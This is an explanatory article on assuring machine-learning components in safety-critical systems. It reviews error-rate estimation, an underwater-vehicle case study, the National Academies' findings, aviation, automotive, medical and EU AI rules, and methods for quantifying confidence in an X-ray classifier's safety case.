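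Images have far too many cells to test them all, so the method tests a sample. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it estimated an error rate of 31.5% for an ordinary network whose test error was 8.5%. On handwritten digits, the estimate was 0.047% and the test error was 2.35%. Some difference is expected, because the method also counts errors on artificially altered images. But the estimate was almost four times the test error in one case and a fiftieth of it in the other, so it depends heavily on modelling choices. A safety case should therefore list it as assumed rather than measured.

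#### The underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues then apply the whole process to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. One fault in their hazard study is that the object detector sends a wrong value to the path planner, which could lead to a collision. Their remedies include a minimum reliability for the classifier and a deferral rule under which the vehicle keeps its maximum safe distance when it is uncertain. A fault tree connects the misclassification to the loss of a safe distance.

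However, Dong and colleagues never set a numerical target for the fault tree. They suggest basing one on the safety records of human divers and remote operators, but say that such records may be lacking. They can therefore estimate the detector's reliability but can't say whether it is good enough. The case study shows how the steps fit together, and its most practical lesson is that organizations should record how safely people do a job before automating it.

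### What the National Academies concluded

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reviews the field as of the end of 2024. It contrasts a leading network's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet with the error rate of one in a billion that designers commonly require of a safety-critical system. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close this gap alone, so engineers must design systems that are safe even though their learned components are not reliable enough.

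There is a gap between the two figures, but they are hard to compare. The 97.0% is a top-5 score from a 2019 paper, and the network's first guess was right on only about 84% of images. The score is also a rate per image, whereas engineers usually state targets per hour of operation, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour.

The committee suggested adding safeguards, such as radar that still works when the camera fails. It also suggested using a confidence threshold, provided the component can reliably measure its own uncertainty. A threshold can reduce errors, but no labelled sample of realistic size could demonstrate an error rate near one in a billion.

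The committee also found that learned components fall short of safety standards because they rely on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events". Training for a low average error sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. The committee therefore wants components that maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operating domain, the full range of conditions the system is designed for. Verifying this is feasible only for a list of situations, not for every input, and the National Academies recommend building such a list. Engineers would divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and set an accuracy target for each according to the harm an error could cause.

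A separate team should then collect its own test data. If several teams write requirements independently and largely agree, that is some evidence that the requirements are valid. The committee accepted that nobody can check certain assumptions before a system is in use, particularly those behind detectors of unfamiliar inputs and departures from the operating domain.

The report is more useful for its account of the engineering process than for any numerical result. Its recommendations would improve the parts of the X-ray case that rest on assumptions and judgment, where the binomial bound does not help.

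### What regulators and standards ask for

In aviation, much of the relevant material is still in draft. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) listed two proposals: detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, and a third issue of its guidance, published in June 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a proposal to apply the specifications to each area of aviation was due in 2026. EASA has already applied its first two guidance papers to some certification projects through special conditions, so projects have not had to wait for the final rules.

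The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing joint guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In its August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, their committee gave June 2026 as its target for publication. EUROCAE planned to publish supporting information a year later.

Road vehicles have three main documents:

- **ISO 21448**, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's design or sensors are inadequate for a situation. Developers must set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and a validation target, such as a number of hours without a hazardous event.
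- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI components and asks for an argument that each one meets its safety requirements. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard.
- **UL 4600** is a standard for safety cases for autonomous products, and its third edition appeared in 2023. The National Academies describe it as requiring evidence and reasoning for each claim, covering design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards.

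The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on change-control plans for medical devices in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a learned component, the tests each change must pass, and its likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the X-ray classifier might allow a new threshold at each hospital if a fresh sample gives a binomial bound below 1%. The bound would then determine whether the change could go ahead, but only for a device the FDA had already reviewed on other grounds.

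The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight. According to the National Law Review, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

| | Performance | Operating limits | Monitoring in use | Human takeover |
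|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Evidence of intended function and robustness | Declared operating domain | Declining performance, changes in the data, incidents | Training, alerts, override and recovery |
| ISO 21448 | Criterion for remaining risk, validation target | Conditions that could trigger a hazard | Field monitoring | Foreseeable misuse, including by drivers |
| UL 4600 | Evidence for every claim | Defined operating domain | Safety indicators that can show a claim is false | Role of people argued in the safety case |
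| FDA change-control plan | Tests for each planned change | Device's authorised use | Described in the plan where relevant | Not its main subject |
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" declared accuracy | Intended purpose | Monitoring by the provider | Ability to override or stop the system |

No requirement in this table makes a statistical bound sufficient by itself. EASA doesn't specify in its paper how much weight such a bound should carry, but it asks for many things a bound can't provide, such as a realistic role for people in abnormal conditions. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

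EASA also suggests that tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all their outputs. A tool that people rely on without such checks should need qualification. By the same reasoning, the X-ray classifier would need strict assurance, since nobody checks the scans it clears.

### Putting a number on confidence in the argument

The X-ray safety case has a 95% confidence level for the binomial bound but none for the case as a whole. Researchers have long disagreed about whether safety cases should have an overall confidence level. Dong and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of machine learning calls for explicitly probabilistic claims. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argued more generally in *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment* (2007) that people deciding whether to use a system need to know how likely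 it is to fail, including the chance that the safety argument is wrong.

Suppose the clinic has a doubt of *x* that the selective error is at most *y*. In the worst case, every cleared scan is wrong if the claim is false. The chance that the next cleared scan is wrong is then at most

$$x + y - xy.$$

With a doubt of 5% and a bound of 0.77%, this is 5.7%. The clinic's doubt would have to be below about 0.23% to bring the result below 1%. This doubt covers everything that might be wrong with the argument, including the labels and the choice of patients, so it is not the δ of the binomial bound.

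The worst case is often too pessimistic. If the clinic can justify assuming that the classifier is no worse than clearing scans at random, at most about 15% of cleared scans would be abnormal when the argument fails. The chance of an error is then at most 0.95 × 0.77% + 0.05 × 15%, or about 1.5%, which is still above the target.

Critics reply that such numbers look more objective than they are. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway reviewed many proposals and found little evidence that any of them would work in practice. Researchers usually supported their technique with one example that gave a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway constructed others that gave implausible answers. A method that averages the confidence in ten equally weighted claims can still return 90% when tests show that one essential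 claim is false. An overlooked hazard doesn't affect the result, because nobody has assigned it a number.

Supporters can answer that a clinic still has to act on its doubt even if it refuses to put a number on it. The worst-case formula also avoids the averaging problem, because a doubt of 100% about an essential claim gives a risk of 100%. But the formula doesn't tell the clinic whether its doubt is 1% or 10%. There is no long record of similar safety cases to check that figure against, whereas the binomial bound comes from counted scans.

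Bloomfield and Rushby take a position between the two in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case, and that developers should check that the reasoning is sound, search actively for reasons it could be wrong, and state which doubts remain. In the X-ray case, the reasoning might be wrong because the sample includes repeat visits by the same patients. The clinic can check for these and remove the duplicates. It can't rule out an overlooked hazard in the same way, so the safety case has to state that doubt and someone has to take responsibility for accepting it.

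This approach seems the most suitable for the clinic, but rough numbers can still help the clinic decide what to work on. If its doubt is about 5%, the risk is 1.5%. Collecting enough scans to lower the bound from 0.77% to 0.5% would then reduce the risk to 1.2%. Better labels and checks on the patient mix that lower the doubt to 2% would reduce it to 1.1%, even with the bound unchanged.
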